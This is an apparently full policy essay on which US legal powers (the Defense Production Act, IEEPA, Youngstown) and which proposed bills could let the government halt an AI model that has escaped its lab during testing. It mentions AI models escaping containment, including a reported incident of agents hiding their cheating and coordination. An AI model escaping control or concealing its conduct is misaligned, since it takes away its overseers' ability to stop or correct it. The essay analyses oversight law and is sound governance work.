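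Cutting a data center's links under the order would isolate any copy of the model inside, but it would also disconnect the hospitals and banks that use the same building. It would barely affect the training run in Texas, which can continue without an internet connection. To stop the run, the government would have to argue that the data center itself is a facility for wire communication, even though it is mainly used for computing.

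### Let rival labs agree to pause

A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act could address the chief executive's worry about rivals. The president would need to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, and could do so the same day. Trump made that finding about munitions in June 2026, when it was still unclear, according to Bloomberg, what the agreements would add to the administration's existing dealings with weapons makers.

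The agreement would take well over a month if the department in charge had no rules in place. The exception for damaged critical infrastructure would not apply, because the escaped model has not damaged any. The training run could therefore finish before the labs had a legal agreement to pause it. Any lab could still stop on its own in the meantime, since antitrust law does not forbid that.

The likeliest objection, that the labs should try sharing test results first, would be weaker after an escape than before one.

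### The eight orders compared

| Order | Best statute | Finding needed | How soon | Likeliest objection | Legal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over test results | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information needed to administer the act | Hours to days | The purpose is safety, not production | Well supported |
| Stop the training run | None | No statute sets one | At once, if the lab obeys | Congress never granted the power | Unsupported |
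| Take custody of weights | Defense Production Act, Title I | Promotes national defense | Days | The lab does not supply weights; sole custody is seizure | Doubtful |
| Cut off foreign users | IEEPA | Emergency over a substantially foreign threat | Same day | The threat began in Texas; answers are exempt information | Well supported |
| Stop cloud rental to foreign persons | IEEPA | Same as above | Hours for a named customer, longer for a general ban | Harmless customers have no link to the threat | Well supported |
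| Direct chips to defensive work | Defense Production Act, Title I | Promotes national defense | A day or two | The work is a pretext for stopping training | Well supported, if the work is real |
| Shut down data centers or links | 47 U.S.C. 606 | Any national emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wire | Minutes | There is no war | Doubtful |
| Let rival labs pause | Defense Production Act, section 708 | Conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense | Over a month | Sharing test results would restrict competition less | Well supported |

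### Truman and the steel mills

With no statute to rely on, a president who wanted to stop the training run could claim that the Constitution itself gives him the power. President Harry Truman tried this argument in 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War.

The union had called a national strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger American soldiers, since almost every weapon needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

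The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces his opinion.

Several details would matter in an AI case. Truman's order cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, but the Supreme Court still struck the order down. The Defense Production Act at that time allowed some seizures, but the government had not used it for this because it considered the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize businesses in labor disputes.

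The government argued that Truman could act as commander in chief. Black replied that keeping factories open was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, so he knew how such claims look from inside an administration. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

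1. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on his own constitutional powers. The result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. When the act conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

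Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem that Truman bypassed. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the concurrence the "gold standard" for analyzing executive power. The center exists to promote Jackson's legacy, but few constitutional lawyers would disagree.

The president's lawyers would try to fit an order to stop training into the first category by calling it an allocation of computing power under the Defense Production Act. They would probably fail unless the government put the computers to use. In the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, three justices wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the major questions doctrine.

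The president would have a stronger claim to the second category than Truman had, because Congress has passed no law on who may halt a training run. Jackson accepted that congressional inaction can sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone. A short halt, backed by evidence that the new model was also about to escape, would have the best chance of being upheld on this basis. A halt of several months would be hard to defend in the same way, because Congress would have had time to act.

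The lab would argue for the third category, noting that Congress limited IEEPA to foreign property and let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse. It could add that in September 2026 the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. That last point is fairly weak, because a bill that stalls in one chamber shows less about Congress's wishes than a proposal Congress rejected while writing a law on the subject, as in 1947. Kennedy's bill also concerned what developers must build rather than what a president may order.

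The lab could also quote Lieu, who said his bill would ensure the government has "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His statement suggests he thought the existing authority was unclear, though a sponsor's statement does not settle what the law is.

The order would probably fall between the second and third categories, and the longer it lasted, the closer it would come to the third. Seizing the weights outright would be nearer to what Truman did.

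Jackson left more room for military action abroad, where he would have allowed "the widest latitude" when a president turns the armed forces "against the outside world". That could help justify a military cyber operation against the copies on foreign servers, though such an operation would raise questions of international law. It offers much less support for stopping a lawful business in Texas. Jackson warned against letting a president gain control over the country's internal affairs by sending troops to a foreign war, which is a good reason to be wary of using a war with Iran to close an American data center.

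### Would the legal gap matter in practice?

What a president could formally order may matter little in practice, because the lab in the example reported its own system's escape and would be under enormous pressure to cooperate. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request without any formal order. Rozenshtein cites an observation by James Baker, a former military judge, that having a potential power available can be "sufficient leverage".

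The timetable of the steel case also supports the skeptic. The companies won an injunction on 30 April 1952, 22 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June. Truman controlled the mills for 55 days under an order that was unlawful from the start, even though the courts moved unusually quickly. On the same timetable, a halt ordered on 1 March 2027 would last until 25 April. By then the government might have caught the escaped model or lost the chance to.

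The skeptic is probably right about the first few days. If the president called the lab and asked it to pause, there is a good chance it would, and no sensible adviser would tell the president to wait for a statute first.

Labs become less likely to comply as time passes. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 despite threats to its business, and a judge provisionally blocked the government's measures 17 days after the company sued. The chief executive in the example has a commercial reason to resume training and can sincerely argue that the new model would help. A lab that is confident in its safety work may be the most willing to resist, whether or not its confidence is justified.

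An order without a statute behind it also lacks the penalties and legal protections that encourage companies to comply. Willfully violating IEEPA can lead to prison, and the Defense Production Act protects companies from lawsuits when they comply with orders under it. If the president told a cloud company to cut off the lab without statutory authority, the company's lawyers would worry about breaking its contract and might ask for a court ruling first.

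The president would also have to stop more than one lab, because if he halted only the Texas run, a competitor could train an equally capable model with the same unexplained fault. But if he halted every large run in the country, each lab could sue, and a lab that won an injunction could resume. The others would then have to decide whether to keep obeying an order their rival no longer had to follow.

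## Should the president alone decide? Arguments and proposals for change

In the example of the escaped model, the government's strongest powers depended on the president agreeing that there was a danger. If he had thought the lab's engineers were exaggerating, he could have left those powers unused, even if every intelligence agency believed the engineers. This arrangement comes from much older statutes, and Congress never chose it for AI.

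### The case for leaving it with the president

Even Goitein, a leading critic of how presidents use emergency powers, accepts the basic reason for having them. Existing laws may not suit a sudden crisis, and Congress, with its two chambers, cannot always change them fast enough. Emergency powers let the president act until the crisis passes or Congress has time to respond. This argument is unusually strong for AI, because an escaped model might copy itself to many computers in an afternoon. But it only supports letting one person act first, and that person need not be the president, since a cabinet secretary can sign an order just as quickly. The need for speed at the start also does not justify leaving an emergency in force for a year.

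The president also sees secret intelligence. If a spy reported that a foreign government was stealing an American model's weights, the White House could act on the report without showing it to Congress or to a panel of outside scientists. In many AI emergencies, though, the lab would hold the most useful evidence, such as training logs and safety test results, and the president has no special advantage in understanding it. In the example, he knew about the escape only because the lab called him.

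Accountability is a better argument for letting the president decide alone. Voters know who the president is and can punish him or his party for a bad decision. Few could name the director of the National Security Agency, and they could not vote out a panel of scientists that wrongly closed a data center. The argument is weaker when the president cannot run again, or when he decides to do nothing, because inaction usually leaves no signed order for voters to judge.

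Moving the emergency finding to another official would also create a practical problem, because Congress gave the powers in IEEPA and the Defense Production Act to the president. If a new AI agency could declare an emergency but only the president could order a cloud company to help, a disagreement between them would result in an official emergency with no response. A proposal to move the finding would therefore have to move some of the powers too.

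### The case against

The National Emergencies Act sets no criteria for an emergency, so a president could declare one because a Chinese chatbot was better than American ones, and could choose not to declare one while an escaped AI model was spreading through American networks.

The president also has no duty to consult anyone who understands AI. The consultation rules in IEEPA and section 708 of the Defense Production Act do not require technical advice. Such advice matters more in an AI emergency than in a hurricane because the signs of a dangerous model can be much harder to recognize than a flooded city. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

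If the president gets it wrong, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end the emergency over his veto.

The government also buys and promotes AI. The Pentagon wanted Claude enough to threaten Anthropic over it, and President Donald Trump has subsidized electricity partly for AI. A president who has promised that AI will make the country richer and stronger has a reason to doubt a report that the country's best model is dangerous.

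This conflict of interest could also lead to the opposite mistake, where a government that badly wants a model on its own terms declares an emergency to get it.

Moving the decision to another department would solve only part of this problem. The commerce secretary works for the same president as the defense secretary, and the president can fire either one for disagreeing.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

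A president can declare an emergency when there is none (a false alarm) or fail to declare a real one (a missed emergency). These errors have different consequences and call for different remedies, though people arguing about presidential power often treat them as one problem.

Declaring an emergency where none exists can destroy a company's business and give the president powers that Congress meant for something else. Courts can repair some of the damage. But *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) points out that presidents have little to lose by declaring an emergency, because courts act slowly and declarations take effect at once. Its publisher, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, is a conservative group that campaigns to limit emergency powers.

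A missed emergency could be much harder to repair if an AI system had spread too widely for anyone to remove it, so people who fear such a catastrophe tend to favor acting early. But if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, the same reasoning can justify acting on almost any warning, and it provides no standard for how strong the evidence should be before a president acts.

Every existing check on the president responds to something he has already done. Courts can review an order only after he issues it. The National Emergencies Act gives Congress a fast-track vote to end an emergency, but not to start one. Emergencies lapse each year unless the president renews them, but this applies only to emergencies he has declared. The Act allows but doesn't require him to declare an emergency, so a judge would have no basis for ordering him to.

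If the president failed to act on a real emergency, Congress could pass a law in response, but the president could veto it. The president could also veto an attempt by Congress to end an emergency declared over a false alarm.

Other officials have narrower powers, such as the health secretary's over epidemics and the Commerce Department's over exports, and governors can declare emergencies in their own states. But none of them can declare a national emergency or use the powers that depend on one.

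The historical record does not show clearly whether a false alarm or a missed emergency is more likely. Goitein counts nine national emergencies that Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term, and considers none of them a necessary response to a true emergency. She notes that he declared the "invasion" at the southern border over, then weeks later relied on the border emergency to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land to the Defense Department. The general history of emergency powers gives reason to fear false alarms, but Trump's reluctance to regulate AI raises the fear that he would miss a real emergency.

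A simple calculation shows why it is hard to reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose that the president and an independent scientist would each recognize a real AI emergency 80 percent of the time, and would each see one in 10 percent of cases where there was none. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

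| Who must agree | Chance of declaring a real emergency | Chance of declaring a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both | 64% | 1% |
| Either one | 96% | 19% |

Requiring both the president and a scientist to sign a declaration nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of real emergencies. Letting either of them declare an emergency alone misses fewer real emergencies but causes more false alarms. If the scientist feared losing her job for disagreeing with the president, she would tend to repeat his mistakes, and both rules would work more like leaving the decision to him.

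Congress could avoid part of this trade-off by letting either person declare an emergency for a few days and requiring both to extend it. A false alarm would then be short, and one person's doubts could not prevent the first response. The main drawback is that emergency powers would expire too soon if only one of them recognized a real emergency.

### The danger of getting used to emergencies

Frazier's warning that fear of AI could make officials use emergency powers routinely, before any emergency occurs, is about false alarms.

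The campaign for a climate emergency is a useful comparison. In 2022 members of Congress and outside groups pressed President Joe Biden to declare one, and the effort attracted 62 cosponsors in the House. John Kerry, then Biden's climate envoy, said they were "very close", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which strongly opposed the idea. Biden never declared one. Climate change was a serious problem, but people had known about it for decades.

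The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* argues that emergencies should be sudden events for which long-term planning is not feasible. It quotes the law professor Babette Boliek, who wrote that "emergency power is not the same as power to address a serious problem." By that standard, the general risk from AI is not an emergency, because experts have warned about it for years and Congress has had time to legislate. The sudden escape of an AI system would be one. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI as a whole a national emergency in his December speech, the kind of claim that ought to worry Frazier.

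Frazier's point about timing is less convincing. If tests showed that a particular model was about to escape, a president who waited for the escape would lose the best chance to prevent it. An order issued beforehand would differ from the routine use of emergency powers if it were based on evidence about a specific system and had a short time limit. The three existing emergencies related to AI have neither feature, so Frazier's prediction about how officials would behave is plausible, even if early action is sometimes right.

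The states offer some evidence that the public can push back. According to National Review's *The ‘Emergency’ Emergency* (2024), courts blocked some governors' emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and legislatures or voters in some states later limited their governors' powers. Those limits came too late for anyone the original orders harmed. They could also make it harder for a governor to step in if the president missed an AI emergency.

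### Stronger checks on the president

Goitein wants Congress to use the powers it already has. Lawmakers could force votes on ending emergencies, refuse to fund particular actions and attach conditions to a department's budget. Cutting off funding works best against expensive actions, such as sending troops to a city. An order telling an AI company to stop selling its model would cost the government almost nothing, so Congress would have little funding to withhold.

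Courts could also examine the facts behind an emergency more closely. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) complains that presidents have tried to turn these powers into blank checks. An essay in The Dispatch, which the Cato Institute also published, calls for "full, nondeferential review" whenever a president invokes an emergency power. Goitein describes several deportation cases in which judges interpreted the statute for themselves but accepted Trump's account of the facts despite evidence against it. She contrasts them with an Oregon ruling in which a judge blocked him from sending National Guard troops to Portland and wrote that deference does not mean "ignoring the facts on the ground".

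In an AI case, a judge applying full review would ask whether the model had escaped. Engineers from the lab and the government could testify, in private if necessary. Such a review would catch an invented emergency, but it would work less well if experts sincerely disagreed about a test result, because the judge might understand the dispute no better than the president did. The prospect of review might also lead a cautious president to wait for more evidence before acting, though he would not usually need to wait for the court, since his order could take effect before the hearing.

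The ARTICLE ONE Act would end emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Representative Chip Roy told National Review that the bill was about "restoring congressional primacy". It would shift the burden of winning a vote to the president, who would need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency.

The idea has had unusually broad support. In October 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center and several conservative groups signed a joint letter that called for reform, and that December House and Senate committees advanced the bill with only one vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. But nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress by May 2026. Democrats will have good reason to revive it when they take control of both chambers in January 2027, though Trump could veto it.

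If the bill had been law in the example, the emergency declared on 1 March would have ended on 31 March, five days before the lab expected to finish training its next model, unless Congress voted to approve it. Congress would probably approve an emergency if the escaped model was visibly causing harm. If the evidence was technical and the parties disagreed about it, a deadlock could end the declaration even though the emergency was real. The president could still place priority orders under the Defense Production Act, which does not currently require a declaration. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would require one.

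Thirty days is long enough for a president to respond to a crisis, and the bill would make it much harder to prolong an emergency declared over a false alarm. But it would not help if a president failed to declare an emergency when one was needed.

### A defense of emergency action

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, think critics overlook some good uses of emergency powers. They explain in Lawfare that, on the traditional view, a government may use these powers only to restore society to its pre-crisis state, by transparent, necessary and proportional means. In practice, governments in the United States and the European Union have also used crises to make lasting changes.

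Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, propose a test for judging such changes in court. To pass, a measure would need a time limit and broad support across parties and political institutions, and it could not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Of their three American examples, only President George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail.

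Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, argue that even this example does not show broad consensus. The Senate had already voted down a rescue for car companies, and Bush used money that Congress had meant for financial institutions. President-elect Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of both chambers supported Bush, but many Republicans opposed him. More generally, Schmidt and Kimbrell worry that frightened people will agree to measures they would normally reject, and that critics will keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. They point out that the Constitution already provides a way to establish consensus, which is to pass a law.

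Chachko and Linos reply that their rule on vulnerable groups guards against agreement produced by fear, and that time limits stop such agreement from having permanent effects. In an AI emergency, the time limits would be more useful than the rule, which would not help much. An order closing every frontier lab would not obviously single out a vulnerable group, so a panicked but bipartisan shutdown could satisfy the rule.

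Schmidt and Kimbrell have the better argument about the car industry, since Congress had considered the question and voted no. But their preference for legislation does not help a president who has to act before Congress can meet. Until then, the support of both parties' leaders is reasonable evidence that the president is not inventing a crisis. A halt of a few weeks to recover an escaped model would fit even the traditional view, because it would be meant to restore control. A permanent ban on training large models would be a change of policy, and leaders who agreed on it could pass a law instead.

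### Giving the decision to someone else

Several proposals would let an official or judge act against a dangerous AI model without a presidential declaration. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give this power to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the homeland security secretary. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a judge would decide.

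Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act. Both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose a pause directly.

The table includes the ARTICLE ONE Act for comparison.

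| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Time limit or review | Mistake it mainly reduces | Mistake it might worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE ONE Act | President, then Congress | Whether Congress approves | Lapses after 30 days without approval | False alarm | Ending a real emergency too soon |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 or 90 days, with a hearing and court review | False alarm | Missed emergency, if the secretary refuses to act |
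| Anthropic's draft | Judge in Washington, D.C. | Imminent catastrophic risk | Judge makes the decision | False alarm | Missed emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Could cause catastrophic harm | Company must obey while it seeks reconsideration | Missed emergency | False alarm |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, with a new regulator | Serious and immediate danger | Sponsors promise due process | Missed emergency | False alarm |
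| MONITOR Act | New regulator | Approval before release | Applies without an emergency | Missed emergency | Holding back safe models |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, then a new agency | Advanced or superintelligent AI | Pause until the agency has rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | Missed emergency | Holding back safe models |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The July 2026 version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a frontier model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present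 or impending".

The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company subject to an order could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

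This would fill the largest gap in the president's existing powers, because an order could restrict a model's development as well as its release. In the example, a provisional order signed on 1 March could have stopped the training run until mid-April. The secretary would still have to show that the unfinished model itself posed an imminent risk, and it is unclear whether its predecessor's unexplained escape would be enough evidence.

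The act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from a president who stretched IEEPA or the Defense Production Act to do the same. But if the secretary refused to act, the president could not fall back on those laws. He could fire the secretary and appoint someone more willing, but that would take time. A president who wanted no order could keep a secretary who agreed with him. The act would therefore do more to prevent false alarms than missed emergencies.

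### Officials first or judges first

Anthropic's draft would allow a judge in Washington to halt a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Those thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before a judge ruled, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the ruling first.

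Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. That is a fair concern if the draft's test would replace the government's other powers. A judge can hold an emergency hearing within hours, but the government would need enough evidence to persuade her when it knew least. On 20 October 2026, four days after Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company would revise it.

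The AI Kill Switch Act prioritizes speed. A company could ask the government to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime and preserve the model's weights and activity records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. General violations would cost up to $2 million per day. The bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, which they would need to carry out an order, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

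However, the Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Tom's Hardware notes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack apparently would not trigger the emergency power. The exclusion might also cover the escaped model in the example, since it broke out during a test. The sponsors presumably wanted companies to test their models without fear of a shutdown, but excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment would achieve that.

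The SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "Serious and immediate danger" is a more flexible standard than a threshold of 50 deaths, so it is easier to use against an unfamiliar danger and easier to misuse. Transformer reported that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act early in 2027, they would not start until well into 2028.

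States could act if federal officials failed to, but Congress might limit their power to do so. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could prevent a governor from acting against a model that the federal government had wrongly judged safe.

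### Making warnings harder to ignore

A president or cabinet secretary is more likely to recognize a real emergency if someone independent has to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire licensed outside organizations to assess their safety measures continuously. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

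This is probably the act's best protection against a missed emergency, but it would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A smaller lab with a dangerous model would have no outside verifier. Each developer would also choose and pay its own verifier, as companies do with auditors, which could make the verifier reluctant to raise the alarm. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

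In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) favors placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in the companies. Government staff would depend less on a company's money, but they would work for an administration that might not want to hear bad news.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would help officials notice a sudden jump in capability before it caused harm. Unlike most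 of the other proposals, it carries little risk of causing a false alarm by itself, because monitoring AI systems does not shut them down.

None of these warnings would oblige the president or a secretary to act. Congress could make them harder to ignore by requiring any official who rejects one to send Congress a written explanation within a few days, confidentially if necessary. The explanation would at least help lawmakers and voters judge the decision. Under the July summary of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order, but the summary does not require the secretary to explain to Congress why a referral was rejected.

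### Rules that do not need an emergency

Congress could also rely less on findings that an emergency exists by regulating dangerous models in advance. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so the company would have to justify the release before an emergency arose. However, a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back safe and useful models for months. Approval before release might also not help with models that companies are still testing or using internally.

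*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. The agency, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

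If Congress passed the bill, the most dangerous projects would be banned even if the president never declared an emergency. The president could still undermine the ban by appointing an agency head who enforced it weakly, but he would be neglecting a legal duty, which is easier to challenge than a decision not to use an optional power.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence, which includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That could cover models much less capable than the word suggests. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might count as artificial general intelligence. A court might therefore have to decide whether the ban applied to a product already on sale, even if nobody had shown it was dangerous.
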